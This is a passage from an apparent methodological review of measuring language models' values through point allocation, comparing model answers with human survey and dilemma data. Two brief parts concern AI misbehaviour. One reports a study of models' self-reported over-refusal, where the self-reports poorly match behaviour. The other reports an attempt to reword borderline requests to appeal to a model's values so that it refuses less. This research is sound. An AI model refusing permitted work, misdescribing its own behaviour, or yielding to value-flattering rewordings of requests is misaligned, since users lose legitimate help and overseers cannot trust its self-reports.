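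A second dilemma shows the difference. Suppose both dilemmas set fairness against loyalty, and half of the people give all their points to fairness in both, while the other half give all theirs to loyalty. A model that gives all its points to one of the two values, chosen at random for each dilemma separately, matches the population on either dilemma alone. But in half of its runs it chooses fairness once and loyalty once, which averages to a profile of 0.5 and 0.5 that no person has.

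Models usually have the opposite problem, as their answers vary too little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer repeatedly in the role of a described person, or persona. The variance between runs was 0.098. Among real people, the variance that the descriptions left unexplained was 0.808, about eight times as much. *CogGym* (2026) ran models repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and found 72% of human variability for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

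Simulated survey samples also vary too little. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), their answers to the World Values Survey had, on average, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of people's answers. They kept about two-thirds of the spread on homosexuality in Singapore, so the shortfall depends on the question as well as the model.

Raising the temperature hardly helps. Yang and Zhang also found little effect in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), where a model's ratings stayed almost the same at temperatures from 0 to 2. Even if a higher temperature did spread the answers out, it would add variance within one respondent without adding respondents.

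Asking a model directly how people would answer works better than having it answer as each person. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o answered 100 opinion questions in the roles of 100 different Americans. The combined answers were at a distance of 0.46 from real survey results, measured with the formula above. When the model described the expected distribution of answers in a single reply, the distance fell to 0.22.

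When a model divides 10 points 5-5, it may be rating the two answers as equally good or estimating that the public is split. The prompt should therefore specify whether to rate the answers or estimate public opinion, and a researcher could ask for both in separate conversations.

### Sorting 140 moral statements

The closest published comparison between people and models uses a Q-sort, which also makes respondents set priorities. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, gave 140 moral statements in English to 35 people and 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The people lived in 22 countries and had 17 native languages between them.

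People and models both arranged 140 statements rather than dividing points. People sorted them on a screen into nine columns, scored from −4 to +4, which held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. The models ranked them by priority, and a program converted the rankings into columns, with the top 8 statements scoring +4, the next 12 scoring +3, and so on. Each model ranked them ten times at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7, for a total of 240 sorts.

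The results were much the same whether the researchers analysed the models' rankings or the columns, so the conversion made little difference. But this doesn't show whether the models would have sorted the statements the same way if they had filled the columns themselves. Someone filling columns can treat 28 statements as equally middling, while a model ranking them must put one in 57th place and another in 58th.

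Zheng and colleagues first looked for groups of people who had sorted the statements in similar ways. They found three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty and Accountability (5). The simplest way to compare a model with these viewpoints is to average its ten sorts and correlate the result with the viewpoint it most resembles. Over the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities were not very close to any of the three viewpoints.

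A check on GPT-5.1 suggests that some of the gap between people and models comes from the instrument. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the model's average sorts under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at 0.7, about as weak as the agreement between models and people. The check used only one model and three runs per wording.

The main scores are harder to interpret. The researchers drew one map of the statements from the three human viewpoints and one from each model's ten runs, then measured how closely each model's map matched the human one. On one measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the highest scores at a temperature of 0 were about 0.37, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. On a second measure, which compares the distances between statements, no model scored above 0.18.

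The human map shows how 35 people disagree, while a model's map shows how its answers vary from run to run. Comparing them treats runs as if they were people. A model that gives the same ranking in every run has no map and can't be scored. This happened with two Qwen models at both temperatures and with Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0. Even a model that reproduced the Empathic Protection sort perfectly in all ten runs couldn't have been scored.

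Stability doesn't help to identify a model's values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs at a temperature of 0 correlated with one another at 0.997, yet its map barely resembled the human one. A model could also get a stability of 1 by copying out the statements in the order it received them, if that order never changed.

A Q-sort can't show whether models concentrate their support more than people do, because everyone has to place the same number of statements in each column. A person who cares intensely about two principles and a person who cares mildly about fifty both have to put eight statements at the top. Point allocation would let their answers differ, which is a good reason to repeat the comparison that way.

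### Who gets the kidney

Studies of organ allocation give more evidence on decisiveness. Earlier researchers had shown people 14 pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and asked which patient in each pair should get the only kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the same pairs, in the same order, to several models, 60 times each.

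Among people, 17.3% of choices went against the majority. Among the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. (The majority here must be each model's own, because Claude disagreed with most people about dependents and would otherwise have had a higher figure.)

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in all kinds of cases, while the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed little overall, though it affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

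The rate of minority choices measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have been certain, so it doesn't show that people would spread their points between the patients. A model that always picks the same patient wouldn't necessarily put nearly all its points on that patient either, since it could still state an allocation of 6-4. The coin flips are better evidence that people would spread their points, because someone who takes that option is hesitating, or at least declining to choose.

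A further experiment shows that choices reveal little about weights. It paired eight types of patient in every possible way, and the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. The 289 people in the comparison made exceptions. The DeepSeek models' choices could come from a model that considers only age, or from one that also gives weight to drinking and health. Suppose a model gives age 6 points, drinking 3 and health 1, and adds up the points in each patient's favour. It always chooses the younger patient, even though 40% of its points are on drinking and health, because an older patient who drinks less and is healthier gets only 4 points to the younger patient's 6.

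Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on decisions by 132 people. The training examples included 30 choices from each person, and the researchers tested the models on 10 more. With the coin flip available, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models also began to choose the coin flip often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A model can therefore learn to choose the coin flip more often without learning when people choose it, and comparing overall rates wouldn't show this.

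The researchers expect the objection that comparing many runs of one model with many people is unfair. They answer that they aren't treating the model as a population. If a hospital consults one system repeatedly, its patients will face the distribution of that system's answers. This is a good defence of the comparison for that purpose. If nearly every hospital used the same model, a view held by 17% of people would almost disappear from the model's recommendations. But it doesn't make the model's runs evidence of how a typical person thinks.

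### When models do choose the coin

Three of the same researchers later got what looks like the opposite result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who were identical except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. Patient B had since stopped and had the same prospects as Patient A. The options were to choose A, choose B or decide randomly.

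In an earlier study, 67.6% of people chose Patient A and 3.2% chose Patient B, which leaves about 29% who took the third option, deciding randomly. The 19 model configurations (12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning) decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. When the researchers tested other wordings of the third option on five of the models, it remained the most popular, with a share of 79% for "decide randomly", 74% for "flip a coin" and 59% for "decline to choose".

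Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the cases used. Models readily choose between patients who differ in age or health, but they don't penalize someone for past behaviour, and they rated doing so as more unfair than people did. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies share only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the contrast may also arise because newer models are more inclined to randomize. The share of random decisions also depended on the format, falling from 83% to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation.

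Choosing "decide randomly" can reflect a firm view rather than doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the third option in every trial, whatever its wording, which suggests a firm view that both patients deserve an equal chance. If the list of answers includes a lottery, a respondent with this view should put all 10 points on it, for an entropy of 0. If the list has only the two patients, the same respondent will probably split the points 5-5, for an entropy of 1. A researcher could therefore describe the same respondent as completely decided or completely torn, depending on the list.

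Many of the models gave nearly the same answer in all ten sessions of a condition, so Hosseini and colleagues' main tests use one average per configuration. Even the 19 configurations aren't fully independent, since 14 of them come in pairs that share a model.

### Verdicts on which people disagree

The kidney cases are artificial, and few people ever make such a decision. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used everyday problems instead, such as whether someone with two children should help to pay for a brother's degree. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum and 51,776 verdicts from the forum's users, about 32 per dilemma. In each verdict, a user judges whether the behaviour was acceptable and gives a reason.

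Models might have seen these posts in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they then collected as many verdicts from each of ten models as people had given, and compared the proportions of human and model verdicts that judged the behaviour acceptable. With only two possible verdicts, the difference between these proportions equals the profile distance defined above.

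The average distance was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Drawing the verdicts from a mixture of models lowered it to 0.22. Agreement was good where nearly everyone gave the same verdict. It was worst where people were evenly split, with distances of about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixture.

Much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a distance of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% agree. Its agreement with people would therefore fall as they disagreed more, even though it always matched the majority. The real models did better than this on the most divided dilemmas, so their verdicts must have varied to some extent. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would do better still on those dilemmas, with a distance of 0.05 where 55% agree, but it would do very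 badly wherever people agree.

These results suggest that a model tends to give one verdict where a group of people gives two. They can't show whether the individual people were torn, because the forum collected only one verdict from each person. A 50-50 split could come from 32 people who would each divide their points 5-5, or from 16 who would answer 10-0 and 16 who would answer 0-10.

The reasons given for the verdicts are more relevant to a profile of values than the verdicts themselves. The researchers used a language model to extract values from the reasons and grouped the results into 60 values, and five people checked the groups. Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

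If people and models gave each value points in proportion to how often they mention it, a model's profile would be much more concentrated than the average human profile. But mentions don't measure points, because someone can name autonomy in every reason and still let it decide very few cases. The human reasons also came from a large number of forum users, and the model reasons from at most ten models. One forum user who judged a hundred dilemmas might keep citing the same few values too.

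The gap is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of the values mentioned averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. Models seem to use a fairly wide range of values in any one dilemma but return to the same ones across dilemmas.

The models' narrow range of values is partly a default that prompting can change. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values to reason from, drawn at random according to how often people mention them on each topic, agreement with people's verdicts improved by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. Some of the gain in diversity comes from the method, though, because the prompts supplied the values.

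### Placing a model among respondents

A direct study could avoid most of these problems by treating the model as one more respondent. People and the model would divide the same number of points among the same answers, with the same instructions. After checking for position effects, the researcher would average the model's valid replies over paraphrases and answer orders and enter that average in the data as a single response.

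The researcher can then compare the model's distance from the nearest person with each person's distance from the nearest other person. In the divided population at the start of this section, every person's distance is 0, while a model that answers 5-5 is 0.5 away from the nearest person. That model stands out even though it matches the mean. A model that always answers 10-0 doesn't stand out, because it matches half of the population and its distance is also 0.

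People should also do the task twice. If a person's allocation typically changes by 0.1 from one week to the next, a model at a distance of 0.1 from that person matches them as closely as they match their own earlier allocation. Without a second round, we can't tell whether a distance of 0.2 is large.

To test whether models are more decisive than people, researchers should compare the entropy of a model's individual replies with the entropy of each person's allocation, rather than with that of the population mean. A claim about language models in general requires testing many models, preferably from different companies, because two versions of the same model may agree for reasons unrelated to the dilemmas.

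## Whether a model's stated priorities match its choices

Suppose a language model divides the points over the expense claim 6-3-1-0, as our respondent did. These numbers may reflect priorities that also affect what the model does elsewhere, such as when it processes expense claims for a company. Or they may just be a plausible answer to a question about points. Economists have the same difficulty when they ask people what cleaner rivers are worth to them, because no market price exists to check the answers. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, adapt economists' tests of such answers to language models. The most relevant tests here check whether an answer is stable, agrees with other measures of the same thing, and matches what the model does.

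### Testing 6-3-1-0

To test stability, a researcher can reword the dilemma without changing the facts. If the answer becomes 5-3-2-0, one of the ten points has moved, a distance of 0.1. Whether that is a lot depends on how much models differ. If another model answers 4-3-2-1, it is 0.2 away from the first model's original answer, so rewording the dilemma changes the answer half as much as switching models does.

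A model's answers should also change when relevant facts change, since a model that answered 6-3-1-0 to every dilemma would be perfectly stable. If the false claim rises from £40 to £4,000, reporting shouldn't lose points. Alexander and Kling had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water if it meant paying a yearly tax. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5's advice was completely stable but gave no information about what the water was worth, because it recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when a household with an income of $75,000 would have to pay $3,000 a year.

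Haiku also failed the agreement test. When asked for the highest tax a richer household should accept, it gave typical answers between $575 and $1,650. For the expense claim, we could ask the model to choose between the answers in each pair. An allocation of 6-3-1-0 implies a winner in all six pairs, and a model choosing at random would match all six about once in 64 attempts.

Predicting choices in new dilemmas is the hardest test of a profile. Fairness came first in our respondent's two-dilemma profile, but in the exam-mark dilemma they gave care 5 points and fairness only 2. The simplest rule, that they will choose the fair answer, therefore fails even on a dilemma used to produce the profile. A profile can predict new choices only if priorities stay much the same from case to case, or if the researcher also accounts for the facts that change them.

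### When models can answer "it depends"

Researchers often compare a model's stated preferences (which values it says matter more in general) with its revealed preferences (what it chooses in particular cases). In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this comparison depends on the options a model has. They took 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and asked 24 models which value in each possible pair should generally take priority. The models also chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, where each action represented one or more of the values. The researchers ranked the values by each method and correlated the two rankings.

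In some versions, the models could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended on the situation.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher in general, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

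When neutral answers were available for the questions about values, models chose them between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The researchers left these answers out of the rankings. This probably explains much of the improvement in the second row, because the stated ranking then contains only comparisons in which the model took a side. (The first row follows an earlier study's protocol, so differences in wording may also have contributed.)

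Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their rankings depended on the few that remained. The low correlations in the third row therefore don't show that the models acted against their values.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as instructions for the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation, and did so consistently for the Claude models.

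Point allocation allows an even split but no refusal. A 5-5 answer could therefore mean that the model rates the two actions as equally good, that the choice depends on missing facts, or that the model would have declined to answer if it could. If models give neutral answers about half the time or more when that option is available, we should expect many even splits, which would pull the profile towards the middle.

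A model might face 100 dilemmas between fairness and loyalty, answering 5-5 in 90 of them and 8-2 in favour of fairness in the other 10. Its average share for fairness would be only 0.53, although it favoured fairness whenever it split the points unevenly. A researcher should report both facts. Letting the model note when its answer depends on missing information would also help.

### Questionnaire scores and everyday choices

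*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 47 people, after excluding eight others who failed attention checks. Everyone first took a 40-item questionnaire about Schwartz's ten basic values, rating how similar they were to the people it described. They then chose among four actions, each representing a different value, in situations from Reddit. In one situation, a father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house without consulting the boy's mother. She could insist that he consult her in future, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

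The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Both correlations cover only ten values, so the difference between them means little. The correlation was weak even for people, who do have values, so a weak correlation does not prove that models have none.

The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or above between models, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues attribute the models' agreement to alignment training. The models may also have agreed because some actions sound better than others. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote all the actions, and in the example, proposing a meeting sounds more reasonable than insisting. The average choices of people and models also correlated at 0.99, which fits this explanation.

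The researchers write that models and people ranked the values similarly but that the models gave higher absolute scores. This can't be a difference in overall level, which a fixed total would remove, as it did for Ann and Ben. The shares of choices already add up to 100%, and the researchers had already subtracted each respondent's average from the questionnaire scores, so no respondent could score higher than another on every value.

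The models' scores must have been more spread out, with more choices for their top values and fewer for the rest. Point allocation would preserve this difference. For example, 6-3-1-0 and 4-3-2-1 both total 10 and correlate at 0.98, but the first gives the top value six points rather than four.

### Questions that give away what they measure

Questionnaires may produce tidy results because models recognize what the questions are about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with the probabilities the models assigned to 520 prewritten replies to real requests for advice or help. Earlier research had linked the replies to values by finding which kinds of people identified with them.

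Long and short versions of the same values questionnaire produced similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. Their correlations with the rankings based on the model's replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. The models could usually identify which value a questionnaire item measured, but they did little better than chance at identifying the value reflected in a reply. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, answers about the same personality trait became less consistent. The evidence for a similar effect on answers about values was weaker.

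By contrast, people's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two measures can be related. The study's main limitation is that a model might never write any of the prewritten replies itself.

When a dilemma includes a reason for the option "say nothing", the answer is easier to score, but a model can also more easily identify the option with care and give care the points that a kind assistant should.

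Models' self-descriptions can fail to match their behaviour even when the questions are designed for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too often, and asked every model each one 30 times. The models' self-descriptions were very consistent, but their average correlation with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies was only 0.09. For caution the correlation was −0.14, even though the raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious.

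### Ratings, choices and free answers

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used the same situations for several tasks, which makes the results easier to compare. They tested 35 model configurations (models with fixed settings) on 5,144 situations. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer without seeing the options.

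Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices. Among these, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. The result met all the researchers' standards in ten of the 17. So ratings predict choices between the same responses, though far from perfectly.

The researchers also derived a profile of ten values from each task. The median correlation was 0.73 between the profiles from ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The two correlations involving free answers are tentative because the main scoring program found no values in nearly half of those answers. No configuration had enough scored text to meet the researchers' standard for comparing profiles.

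In another task, models chose between their own earlier answer and the prewritten ones. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own, and the median model chose it in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons. This matters for point allocation because the list may not contain what the model would recommend. For the expense claim, a model might suggest giving the colleague a week to correct the claim and reporting it only if they don't. The model couldn't express that plan by dividing 10 points among our four answers. A researcher could collect open-ended answers first and add any common ones to the list.

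### From rankings to new situations

In an Alignment Forum post, a researcher named Tim tested whether a ranking of a model's values can predict its later behaviour. The rankings came from models' answers to an existing collection of 43,960 chat questions, not from their claims about themselves. Each question set two values against each other, and an automatic grader scored how strongly the answers expressed each value. Tim used 90% of the questions to rank 3,302 values for each model, then predicted which value the answers to the rest would express more strongly. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

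Tim then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. The rankings mostly predicted which value came out ahead, but the test had only 20 pairs of values, chosen because the rankings predicted large differences. In another test, Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's top values. This generally didn't make the model less likely to refuse, perhaps because training had given it firmer rules about refusals. Tim calls the work an interim note.

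These rankings use past behaviour to predict new behaviour. Point allocation has to predict behaviour from numbers that a model states, which is harder. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, come closer to testing this. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in safety and efficacy, and estimated from the choices how much weight each of four attributes had. The estimates predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But the attribute that a model named as most important matched the most important one according to the estimates only 61.0% of the time. The result was about the same, at 61.3%, when the model was asked to score every attribute from 0 to 1.

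*Self-Interpretability* (2025) compared the weights models reported with weights that were already known, because the researchers had trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose according to them. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50. Stated weights therefore contain information about choices, but with correlations of this size, a model could easily report the wrong value as its most important.

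### No stable values, or several real tendencies

The best evidence for the view that models have no stable values to measure is that their choices can be inconsistent in ways that random error doesn't explain. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports such inconsistencies in seven open models. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

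The researchers suggest that a model may combine several rankings, each consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. However, their method also found almost five rankings of US cities by population in one model, OLMo 3 7B. The model probably doesn't have five different opinions about which city is bigger, so we shouldn't treat the rankings this method finds as separate sets of values.

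Other results suggest that models have at least some stable preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of their other choices in the same format. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then carried out the one they chose. The models broadly agreed on which kinds of question they preferred, and more capable models contradicted themselves less often.

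The other interpretation is that each format measures a different but real tendency. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) support this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives elsewhere, changed by a median factor of 2.47. These shifts were systematic and much larger than the effects of rewording the question. If points behaved similarly, reporting's 2-to-1 lead over saying nothing could grow to almost 5 to 1 in one context and disappear in another.

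The second interpretation fits the evidence better, but it can make any result look meaningful. The models that Contreras tested had a real tendency to describe themselves in a certain way, but it predicted almost nothing about their behavior. It seems reasonable to call something a measure of values only to the extent that it predicts choices outside its own format. By that standard, ratings and choices do moderately well in some models, questionnaires do badly, and nobody knows how well dividing points would do.

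### An experiment with points

A direct test would need several hundred dilemmas, each with four answers, one each for fairness, loyalty, care and caution. On half of the dilemmas, each model would divide points, rate the answers and make forced choices in separate conversations, with the answers in varying order. On the other half, it would only choose. The researcher would then use each format's results from the first half to predict the choices in the second.

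To show that points measure something about a particular model, they would have to predict its choices better than the most popular answer among other models does. Beating chance wouldn't be enough, because the models in *Knowing But Not Doing* chose almost identically, so the most popular answer might already predict a model's choice very well. Comparing points with ratings and forced choices would also show whether dividing a fixed pool adds anything.

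Some of the new situations should require the model to act. For example, it could process a batch of ordinary expense claims that includes a false one, with tools to notify the finance department, approve the claim, write to the employee or ask the policy team for advice. The instructions wouldn't mention values or dilemmas. If the model's points predicted its forced choices but not these actions, the points would describe what it advises but not how it behaves.

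The experiment should also test whether the size of the lead in points predicts the model's choices, or only which option ranks higher. The researcher could reduce the false claim step by step from £4,000 to £4 and note when the model stops reporting it. If points measure strength of preference, a model that gives reporting 9 points and the private request 1 should stop at a smaller amount than a model that gives them 5 and 4. If the size of the lead doesn't affect when the model stops, researchers would be safer using only the ranking.

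People should be given the same dilemmas and choices as the models, and work through the same batch of claims in a simulated office. People's questionnaire scores and choices correlated at only 0.41, so without a human comparison we might expect more consistency from a model than people show.
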